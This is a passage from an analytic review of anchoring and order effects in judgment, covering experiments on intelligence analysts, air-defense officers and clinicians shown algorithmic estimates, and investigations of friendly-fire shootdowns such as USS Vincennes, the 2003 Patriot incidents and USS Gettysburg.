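This makes the problem a hard test for ACH but a fair one, because base rates also matter in real intelligence work. An earlier threat assessment plays a similar role to a base rate because it summarizes what was known before the latest evidence arrived. Analysts who consider only the new evidence avoid anchoring on the old assessment but lose the information in it.

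Only 5 of the 25 analysts relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as the fifth step requires. Another 19 counted the evidence on both sides, which was probably an improvement, but it means the experiment tested what analysts do after a short course rather than ACH as its inventor intended. With 25 people in each group, the experiment was also likely to detect an effect only if it was large.

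This was also not a test of anchoring, because the analysts received all the facts at once and no earlier assessment. Dhami and colleagues argue that a technique that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to work on messier ones. But a matrix might be more useful when there are hundreds of reports to remember than when there are 12 facts on a page. The best evidence against this possibility is the *Iowa* experiment, in which ACH showed no clear benefit to analysts even with 60 items. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* also found no support for the claim that ACH improves probability judgments.

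### What did improve accuracy

Mandel and colleagues achieved a much larger improvement by correcting the analysts' answers afterward. The probabilities of the four tribes should add up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 177 percent among analysts who used ACH and 154 percent among the others. The researchers replaced each set of answers with the closest set that added up correctly. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent would become 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, a total reduction of 61 percent. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three analysts.

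Part of the improvement had little to do with the analysts' skill. Someone who knew nothing and gave each tribe 25 percent would have had an error of 13.5 points, smaller than the typical analyst's even after the correction. But the average of all 50 analysts had an error below 13.5 points. Larger groups of analysts also ranked the tribes more accurately, whereas averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking, so the analysts' judgments contained useful information.

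Averaging can't remove an error that all the analysts share. If 50 analysts have read the same report and it has raised each estimate by 10 points, the average will also be 10 points too high. An agency that wants averaging to reduce anchoring would need at least some of its analysts to make their estimates before seeing the previous estimate.

In the paper in Collyer's volume, Tolcott describes BAUDI, an experimental US Army program from the early 1980s. Analysts entered a starting probability for each hypothesis and then estimated how likely each new report would be if that hypothesis were true. The program combined these numbers using Bayes' rule. Analysts who used it were better at judging the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. Unlike ACH, this method uses base rates and supporting evidence, but the analyst still supplies every number, and an early preference for one hypothesis could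 influence all of them.

### Transparency and the audit trail

Supporters of ACH can reply that it has purposes other than accuracy. A completed matrix shows a supervisor which hypotheses the analyst considered and which evidence determined the conclusion. According to Dhami and colleagues, Heuer also argued that it helps people working together see where they disagree and keep the argument from becoming personal.

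An audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, 9 of the 25 analysts who used ACH reached a final conclusion that did not match their revised matrix. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow reached conclusions consistent with it. Only one ACH user applied the rating scale consistently across items.

The supporters have something of a case here, because the matrix made these inconsistencies visible. A supervisor who spotted one could ask the analyst to explain it. The untrained analysts' notes were consistent where researchers could check them, but nine of the 25 analysts did not leave enough to check.

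Analysts can be transparent without the fifth step, though. British Defence Intelligence already teaches a variant in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up all the scores. This seems to be a better method, since it keeps the matrix and uses the supporting evidence that ACH discards, although Dhami and colleagues criticize it as a departure from ACH. They also describe an experiment with 20 students by Murukannaiah and colleagues, in which software prompted some of the students to state their assumptions and answer critical questions about their argument. Those students' reasoning was more explicit and easier to repeat than that of students who used ordinary ACH software.

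A matrix is less informative about anchoring because an analyst who judged the evidence afresh and one who consulted the last report while rating it can enter identical ratings. The same would be true if software suggested ratings and the analyst only had to approve them, much as audit staff did with forms that already contained last year's answers. To detect the anchor's influence, the analyst would have to record a rating before seeing anyone else's, and the file would have to keep both ratings.

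## Simulator experiments with air-defense officers

Air-defense officers also combine reports that arrive one after another, but they may have only minutes to do it. When radar detects an unknown aircraft, the air-defense system opens a track, its record of one detected object. The officer then gathers cues, such as whether the aircraft is following a commercial air route and whether it answers a radio warning. Each cue changes the officer's estimate of how likely the aircraft is to be hostile, and the officer eventually has to decide whether to fire.

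In a simulator, researchers can give officers the same cues about the same aircraft in different orders. If the first cue works as an anchor, officers who see a suspicious cue first should end up more suspicious than those who see a reassuring one first, which would be a primacy effect. Most of these experiments tested a theory that instead predicts a recency effect.

### The Hogarth–Einhorn model

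Hogarth and Einhorn published the best-known version of the theory in 1992. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, explain its main idea: people anchor on what they currently believe, then adjust according to how strongly each new item supports or contradicts it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) gives the version for judging whether a single claim is true. Belief runs from 0 to 1, and evidence from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favor):

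New belief = old belief + weight × new evidence

The weight is 1 minus the old belief if the evidence supports the claim, and equal to the old belief if the evidence contradicts it. The more strongly people believe a claim, the more they react to evidence against it and the less to evidence for it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

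Suppose an officer starts with a belief of 0.5 that an aircraft is hostile, then learns that it is not on a commercial route, which counts as evidence of 0.6. The weight is 0.5, so the new belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The aircraft then identifies itself by radio as an airliner, which counts as −0.6. The weight is now 0.8, so the belief falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. If the radio message comes first, the belief falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68.

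The officer therefore learns the same two facts in both cases, but thinks the aircraft is probably friendly in one and probably hostile in the other. If the cues are independent and equally strong, they should cancel out and leave the officer's estimate at 0.5 in either order.

The model predicts no order effect when all the cues point the same way. For example, cues of 0.6 and 0.3 raise the officer's judgment from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order. When two cues conflict, the model predicts that the first will have too little influence on the final judgment, even though this is a theory of anchoring.

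### Patriot officers at Fort Bliss

Adelman and his colleagues tested the model on US Army officers trained to operate Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1992) began the series. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), a short paper by the same two researchers, describes an experiment on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the order of information changed both how officers identified aircraft and what they did about them, in line with the theory. A paper-and-pencil test that Adelman and colleagues published in 1993 also supported the model.

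In the next simulator experiment, published in 1996 as *Research with Patriot air defense officers*, the order of the same information again changed the officers' probability estimates, identifications and decisions to engage. But this time the earlier information had more influence.

The effect on engagement decisions is important because anchors don't always change what people do, as the mailed embolism case showed.

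Adelman and colleagues attributed the primacy effect to officers putting too much weight on early information and then reinterpreting later cues to fit it. An officer who already suspects an aircraft is hostile might take its claim to be an airliner as a trick. An officer who heard the claim first might assume the aircraft had left the air route to avoid a storm.

The model doesn't allow for this, because it treats the strength of each cue as fixed. If the officer in the example explains away most of the second cue, so that it counts as 0.2 instead of 0.6, the recency effect becomes a primacy effect:

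| Order of cues | Belief after first cue | Final belief, second cue at full strength | Final belief, second cue mostly explained away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the air route, then airliner reply | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Airliner reply, then off the air route | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

With cues this strong, overweighting the first one could not produce a primacy effect in the model without reinterpretation. Even if the first cue made an officer certain that the aircraft was hostile, a conflicting second cue at full strength would lower the officer's estimated probability of hostility to 0.4, and an officer who started out certain it was friendly would end at 0.6. Reinterpretation therefore seems to be the more important of the two causes, at least if the rest of the model is roughly right.

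A later study, published in 1997, included two-person teams. In his talk on this research, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman reported that the order of information could lead both individuals and teams to interpret the same information differently and reach different conclusions. Officers favored earlier information (primacy) when they could explain away the latest information, and favored the latest information (recency) when they could not.

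This could reconcile the conflicting results, but it also makes the theory easier to fit to any result. For a strict test, researchers would have to decide in advance which cues officers can explain away, preferably by asking other officers.

A second person probably failed to prevent the effect because teammates who watch the same track get the cues in the same order and so tend to make the same error. A colleague who joined later and read the cues in a different order might help more.

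### Pattern matching or bias?

In 2001, Perrin, Barnett and colleagues published *Information order and outcome framing*, a study of active-duty US Navy officers in a realistic air-defense task. The order of information affected these officers' judgments too. But Perrin and colleagues argued that the effect came from pattern matching, in which experienced people compare a developing situation with ones they know, and should not count as a bias.

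*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes studies of how naval personnel rate threats, which give some support to this description. The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defense roles. They seemed to decide early what kind of aircraft they were looking at, such as an airliner or a military jet. This gave them a template of cues to check, values to expect and a baseline threat rating.

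The officers typically used 6 to 13 of the 18 cues the researchers identified, and checked them in a fairly fixed order. The most important cue was where the aircraft came from, followed by its response to an electronic identification signal. The officers then moved the threat rating up or down from a baseline. For an aircraft near the coast, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots added 1.8.

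Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that participants switched templates when the data didn't fit. In about 36 percent of cases with unexpected data, participants offered an explanation for it, much as the Patriot officers did. The first classification therefore resembles an anchor, because it supplies a starting rating and influences which evidence the officer looks at. But unexpected data on just one of the six most important cues was likely to change participants' ratings, even if they kept the template. The researchers inferred the templates from participants' judgments and did not study how templates form.

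Pattern matching can excuse an order effect, depending on what the order represents. The order of an aircraft's own actions can be evidence. An aircraft that turns toward a ship after a warning is more worrying than one that was flying toward the ship and turns away when warned, so an officer is right to treat the two differently.

The order in which the crew looks things up is different from the order in which events happen. An air route is in the same place whether the officer checks it before or after using the radio. If the order of those checks determines whether the officer fires, the decision is arbitrary, just as a criminal sentence is arbitrary when it depends on a throw of the dice. Pattern matching may explain how the officer reached the decision, but it doesn't make the decision consistent. An experiment could separate the two cases by varying when the crew receives each cue while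 the display shows when each event happened.

### Does practice remove the effect?

In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996) tested whether the order of evidence still matters after practice with rapid feedback, which air-defense officers seldom get. They trained 40 psychology students on a simulator the US Navy had commissioned.

Each student used two cues, the air route and the radio reply, to classify 50 aircraft as friendly or hostile, and learned after each one whether the answer was correct. An aircraft on a commercial route was friendly 80 percent of the time, and so was one that identified itself as an airliner. When both cues suggested a friendly aircraft, it was friendly 94 percent of the time, and when they conflicted, it was friendly half the time. Half the students always received the route first, and the rest always received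 the radio reply first.

The students learned many of these probabilities quite well, but they showed a recency effect. When an aircraft was off the route but claimed to be an airliner, students who got the claim last were more likely to call it friendly. With the opposite conflict, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. After the 50 trials, the students rated a new aircraft on a scale from 0 to 100 as they learned each fact about it. Those who learned last that it claimed to be an airliner gave clearly friendlier ratings.

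The practice gave students limited information. Each combination of conflicting cues appeared in only about 8 of the 50 aircraft, and no student practiced with both orders. Students could learn from the feedback that conflicting cues meant even odds, but not that the order was irrelevant.

Recency also doesn't easily explain why students who had practiced with the route first were more likely to call the off-route "airliner" friendly during practice but gave more hostile ratings afterward. People's ratings are therefore not always a good guide to their decisions.

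*Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) extended this work with three experiments in which participants again used route and radio cues to classify planes. Their classifications and stated beliefs still showed recency effects, including when one cue was more informative than the other. However, recency can fade with enough training in this kind of task, so practice may help some people more than these experiments suggest.

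### A threat score based on officers' judgments

Liebhaber and Feher also describe a program that calculates a threat score from the cues and weights that naval personnel used. When the researchers compared its ratings with those of 17 experienced people, the correlation was 0.71, and the program performed within the range of the human experts.

This agreement shows that the program imitates officers fairly well, not that its scores are accurate. If officers give too much weight to an aircraft's origin, a program built from their judgments will probably do the same. An officer who sees a matching score may become more confident, even though the score partly copies the officer's own way of thinking.

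Air-defense officers told Liebhaber and Feher that threat was too fuzzy to express as a number, and that a number would suggest false precision. The researchers therefore recommended a graphic display with the words "high", "medium" and "low". They also wanted the display to show how much each cue had changed the rating, because listing the cues by importance would not stop officers from relying on the first few. These recommendations rest partly on the officers' opinions, and people who distrust a number can still be influenced by it, as were the estate agents who denied using the list price.

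### What simulators capture and omit

The Patriot experiments are closer to real work than most research on anchoring. The participants were trained officers who used simulators of their own weapon system, and the researchers could record whether they chose to engage. The experiments also held the evidence constant, which investigators of real shootdowns can't do.

Other parts of the job are harder to reproduce. A ship's combat information center, the room from which the crew directs a battle, has more than 20 consoles, according to Liebhaber and Feher. Officers there watch many aircraft at once, listen to voice messages and write some of the important data on a whiteboard. They may miss or forget an early cue, which would weaken a primacy effect, or they may be too busy to reconsider an early identification, which would strengthen it. Officers in a simulator also don't expect to die or to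 kill airline passengers.

Asking for a probability after every cue could also change the result. The Hogarth–Einhorn model predicts a recency effect when evidence conflicts and people update their beliefs step by step. Officers who must state a number after each cue are more likely to update this way. In real operations, they may wait for several cues before forming a view.

The experiments with students also used an even mix of friendly and hostile aircraft, whereas hostile ones are very rare in most real operations. The mix affects how much an officer should react to a suspicious cue. By Bayes' rule, a cue strong enough to raise the probability of an attack from 50 to 80 percent should raise it from 2 percent to only about 8 percent. The Hogarth–Einhorn model predicts that people would go from 2 percent to about 61 percent, because they react most strongly to evidence against what they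 believe. Such an overreaction by officers would be dangerous, but experiments with an even mix can't show whether it happens.

The Patriot experiments are about 30 years old, and no one appears to have repeated them with serving officers and modern displays. Psychologists still use the model and find recency in other settings. For example, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Schreiner and colleagues in which people often gave too much weight to the most recent outcome. But these results do not settle what trained officers would do, because the 1996 experiment found the opposite effect in a task where officers could explain away the latest cue.

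## What investigations of air-defense misidentifications show

Investigators of real shootdowns study crews who believed they were under attack, a belief no simulator can fully reproduce. They can often compare what the crew believed with what the radar recorded. But they can't rerun the event with a different first label, so they can't measure an anchoring effect directly. Their findings are more useful for tracing where a wrong label came from and what happened to the evidence against it.

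Much of that evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio signal to an aircraft, whose transponder replies with a code. Silence is harder to interpret than a reply, because neither an enemy nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the event from testimony and the ship's data recordings.

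Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew had reason to expect an air attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around the July 4 holiday, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

The first label came from a standing instruction to treat every track from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". About three minutes after takeoff, the identification supervisor announced an F-14. The supervisor had checked the commercial flight schedule, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The supervisor had also seen a military-mode IFF code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on a large display.

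The signal probably came from another aircraft. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the device that read IFF codes kept reading signals from near the airport, because an operator had to change its range setting by hand. Atmospheric conditions let radio signals travel unusually far that day, so the device could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

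The ship's computer recorded only the airliner's real code, which was in a mode that civilian aircraft use. One officer stood up and told the captain that the track was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). The captain raised a hand in acknowledgment, and no one else questioned the F-14 label. On the military distress frequency, the crew's warnings changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and then "Iranian F-14".

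In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who was following the track, reported that the aircraft was descending. It was actually climbing the whole time:

| Distance from the ship | Recorded altitude | Coordinator's recollection | Other operators' recollections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles | About 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
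| 10 nautical miles, at missile launch | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet | 6,000 to 8,000 feet |

After consulting a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist about the discrepancy, Fogarty concluded that the coordinator had distorted the data in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The investigation's term for this is "scenario fulfillment". The crew expected an attack in which a fighter takes off, ignores warnings and dives at the ship. The first two steps seemed to have happened, so the coordinator may have supplied the third.

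Expectancy is a belief about what is about to appear that shapes how people read ambiguous data. Scenario fulfillment is an extreme form of it, in which people misread even clear data, such as an altitude of 12,000 feet on a console. The Patriot officers in simulators did not go that far. They explained away cues but did not report the opposite of what the display showed.

Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator confused altitude with range. The coordinator recalled an altitude of 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, then 10,000 feet at 10 miles, and reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Someone who misread the range in miles as thousands of feet would have reported the same figures. If so, the F-14 label did not cause the error, though it may have made the error easier to believe.

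The captain's main adviser on air defense could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he relayed the report without looking. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither the altitude nor the F-14 label was critical. He argued that without the label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Fogarty listed 16 main reasons for the captain's decision, and most of them would have applied to any unidentified aircraft on that course.

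Crowe's argument is stronger for the altitude than for the label. Before the coordinator reported a descent, the captain had already announced that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. But he announced this about a minute after hearing "F-14", and the commander who approved it also relied on that label. The captain then held his fire at 20 miles, partly because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals, so he still had some doubt that the last reports could have removed. The track had also been labeled "assumed hostile" only because of where it came from, and Crist ordered a correction to the instruction behind that label.

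Another American ship, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft from about 18 miles to the east. Its captain judged the aircraft was not a threat, based partly on its course and on what an F-14 could do to a ship. Two crew members recalled an assessment that it was a flight for pilgrims. The F-14 label therefore didn't make firing inevitable, but Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

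Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, did not identify Flight 655 as an airliner, although some accounts claim it did. Aegis combines radar and other data on the crew's displays, and Crowe pointed out that no one had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. It recorded a climb and a civilian code, from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was probably an airliner. But people supplied all the labels, so the crew did not reject a correct identification by the system. Fogarty concluded, however, that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

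### Patriot batteries in 2003

In the Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot system itself misidentified the aircraft. On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a British Tornado approached on its way back to base. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight toward them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

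The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. Patriot's software identified missiles by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them.

The crew's IFF check seemed to confirm the label, but the software had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track, so the crew learned little new from the check. The Tornado did not reply because its transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning.

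The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognize false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of friendly aircraft.

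Anchoring adds little to this explanation. The crew had almost no evidence against the label, and a rational crew who believed what they had learned about Patriot would probably have fired too. They were like the online workers who followed a model they had good reason to trust. American investigators concluded that the crew acted in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

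The Register (2004) reported that the British inquiry had blamed a "system error". That is a more accurate explanation than anchoring if the "system" includes the training, the missing equipment and the Tornado's transponder. Caplin (2004), the responsible minister, likewise told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

In the second shootdown, Patriot misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The pilot, who was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, died. Less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what went wrong. It identified three general shortcomings: IFF performed very poorly, air-defense units shared too little information, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war in Iraq.

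Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had recognized all nine missiles but mislabeled one flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false missile labels, and only 18 percent of its missile labels would have been correct. The same software's missile labels would be correct much more often in a war with more missiles and fewer friendly aircraft.

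The board recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if they also had information the software lacked, such as a better picture of friendly flights. An operator who sees only the missile symbol and a missing IFF reply has little basis for rejecting the software's classification.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

Just before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its crew ejected. The second missed the other jet by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

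The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night. According to Marine Corps Times' account of the investigation, which the Navy released in December 2025, Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They tagged the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, a missile was a natural explanation for a fast object coming toward the ships. Expectancy therefore explains the wrong label better than anchoring does.

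IFF and Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, should have corrected the mistake, but both had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working. Gettysburg had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, restoring it only shortly before the shooting, and a radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar.

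Investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Suppose an officer thinks an object is equally likely to be a missile or a friendly jet, and then gets no IFF reply. If friendly jets fail to reply 2 percent of the time, the probability of a missile rises to 98 percent. If they fail to reply half the time, it rises only to 67 percent. An officer who does not know that IFF is faulty will therefore be far too confident that the object is a missile, even without anchoring.

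People elsewhere in the strike group noticed signs of the mistake. The group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a cruise missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, and the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. But the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so much of this information probably came too late to save the first jet.

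The investigators also criticized the crew's preparation. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's attack on the Houthis. Its captain was surprised to learn that jets from that attack were now defending the ships against drones and missiles. A summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor integrated training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, but does not mention the faulty equipment. The omission makes the shootdown look more like a purely human error than it was. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

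The Gettysburg investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither responsible nor prudent". Fogarty called the Vincennes captain's decision prudent, although about 290 people died as a result. The verdicts differ partly because Fogarty judged the decision by the information the captain had received and used, whereas the Gettysburg investigators judged it by all the information available to the captain, who they thought could have understood and reduced the problems with equipment and training. Neither verdict is evidence about how strongly a first label influenced the crew.

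### Friendly fire in 2026

Official findings on misidentifications in the war between the United States and Iran are still too brief to show what the people involved saw or believed. In March, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites a press report, which The War Zone could not confirm, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired at all three. If the report is right, investigators will need to know what the pilot saw and heard as well as what appeared on radar screens on the ground.

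On December 4, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that a preliminary military assessment blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The full investigation is still under way. The other crew may have misidentified the F-16, or they may have aimed at a real enemy and locked on to the wrong object. Only a misidentification could involve anchoring on a label.

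### Anchoring, expectancy or system error

Anchoring helps to explain a misidentification if the crew had evidence against the first label and gave it too little weight because of that label. By this test, anchoring is a plausible part of the explanation for Vincennes but is hard to find in the other cases:

| Incident | Wrong label and its source | Evidence against the label | Most likely main cause |
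|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | "Assumed enemy" from a standing instruction, then "F-14" from an operator | A climb and a civilian code, both available on the ship | Expectancy and a misattributed signal, perhaps reinforced by the label |
| Tornado, 2003 | "Anti-radiation missile" from software | A change in flight path, if the crew had waited | System error and training to trust the system |
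| US F/A-18, 2003 | "Ballistic missile" from software | Not public | Probably system error |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | "Unknown", then "cruise missile", from the crew | Friendly symbols and radio calls, mostly too late | Expectancy and failed equipment |

Even for Vincennes, it is hard to separate anchoring from expectancy. The crew expected an attack before the aircraft took off, and that expectation could have distorted their judgment without any label. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give some crews the same warnings but different labels, and others the same label but different warnings. The distinction matters because hiding an early label might reduce anchoring, but a crew that already expects an F-14 may come up with the same label unaided.

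The investigations also can't show that crews cling to first labels more than they should. In every such shootdown, the crew held a wrong belief until it fired, because a crew that corrected the belief in time would not have fired. Suppose crews accept the first label on 1,000 tracks, and it is right on 980 of them. An investigator who sees only the 20 failures will find that the crew kept a wrong label every time, even though accepting the first label was usually correct. Crews may also have rejected many other false labels in cases that no one investigated.

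According to the Defense Science Board's figures, Patriot crews fired at nine real ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so the missile labels that led them to fire were right nine times out of 11. Eight of the nine missile engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. Crews who waited longer might have spared the two aircraft but let some of the missiles through. The figures leave out cases where crews held their fire despite a false missile label, so they don't measure how well crews told true labels from false ones.

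Hindsight is also a problem for both witnesses and investigators. One operator on Vincennes remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty matched this to the altitude recorded 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. Data recordings are more reliable than memories like this, but they show only what information was available, not whether anyone looked at it.

Navies could learn more from recordings of ordinary patrols and exercises, which include tracks that crews identified correctly. The Vincennes recordings captured many of the operators' button presses, so similar data could show when crews applied and changed labels. The most informative tracks would be those first mislabeled as "friendly" or "hostile". If crews corrected a false "friendly" much faster than a false "hostile", that would suggest caution or an expectation of attack. If they were equally slow to correct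 both, even with good contrary evidence on the screen, anchoring on the first label would be a more likely explanation.

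## Experiments with clinicians and judges shown a machine's estimate

Researchers can show a machine's estimate to some clinicians or judges and withhold or change it for others, which accident investigators cannot do.

### Pathologists and tumor cells

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure to know whether a sample contains enough tumor DNA for a genetic test. Just over half of the experts had more than 15 years' experience. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working program that was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

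| Average error | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No countdown | 13.6 points | 11.7 points |
| 10-second countdown | 15.3 points | 12.2 points |

The experts were more accurate with the AI. To measure the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues used a regression to find how to weight the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate to best predict the expert's second estimate. The weights were 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's. With the countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48.

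The researchers also counted how often experts changed their minds for the worse, judged by whether their estimates fell on the correct side of 25 percent tumor cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong one. In another 29, an expert corrected a mistake after seeing a correct AI estimate. The countdown did not make the harmful changes more common, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. Experts with more experience relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

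The regression weights are weaker evidence of anchoring than they seem, because no group judged the images twice without the AI. Even if the experts had ignored the AI and made a fresh estimate, their second answers would have resembled the AI's, because both would have been close to the truth. If the true percentages have a standard deviation of 25 points, and the experts and the AI both make independent errors of about 15 points, the regression will give the experts' first estimate and the AI's estimate weights of about 0.42 each, even if the AI has no influence. Experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would raise the weight on their first estimate.

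The results on time pressure and experience have the same weakness. Hurried or inexperienced people probably give less consistent answers, which would make them look more reliant on the AI. Some of the 38 harmful changes could also have happened on a second look without the AI. But guessing again would not by itself have reduced the average error, so the AI probably did influence the experts, unless they had improved with practice.

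Rosbach and colleagues found that the weight of the AI's estimate was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Experts may have been partly able to tell good advice from bad. It may also be that experts whose first estimates were badly wrong made better second estimates, which in those cases would usually be closer to the AI's.

### General practitioners and cancer risk

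In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) avoided this problem by asking for the second estimate immediately. They gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) 20 written cases of patients who might have bowel cancer. For each case, the GP estimated the risk, saw the estimate from QCancer, an established risk calculator, and could then revise their answer. GPs who wanted to keep their first answer had to type it again, so that they would not keep it just to save effort and be counted as resisting QCancer's estimate.

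The average weight of advice was 0.54, meaning that GPs moved on average about halfway from their first estimate to the calculator's. But only 12 percent of responses landed near the middle. GPs ignored the calculator in 29 percent of responses and adopted its figure in 27 percent. This looks more like a case-by-case choice between the two estimates than a steady pull toward the calculator's. GPs who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less.

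Pálfi and colleagues wrote the cases almost entirely from facts that QCancer uses, so the GPs had very little information that the calculator lacked. QCancer's designers derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients, and in a separate test it distinguished patients with cancer from those without about 90 percent of the time. Its estimate probably deserved a weight close to 1, so the GPs seem to have relied on it too little. Half of them had read about its origins and accuracy, but this made no clear difference to how far they moved toward its estimate. A lower weight would be more reasonable in a real consultation, where the GP can also see and question the patient.

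The effect on decisions was smaller. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), by the same team, reports that GPs' inclination to refer a patient changed 26 percent of the time, but they reversed their decision only 3 percent of the time. The mailed embolism case showed a similar gap between estimates and decisions.

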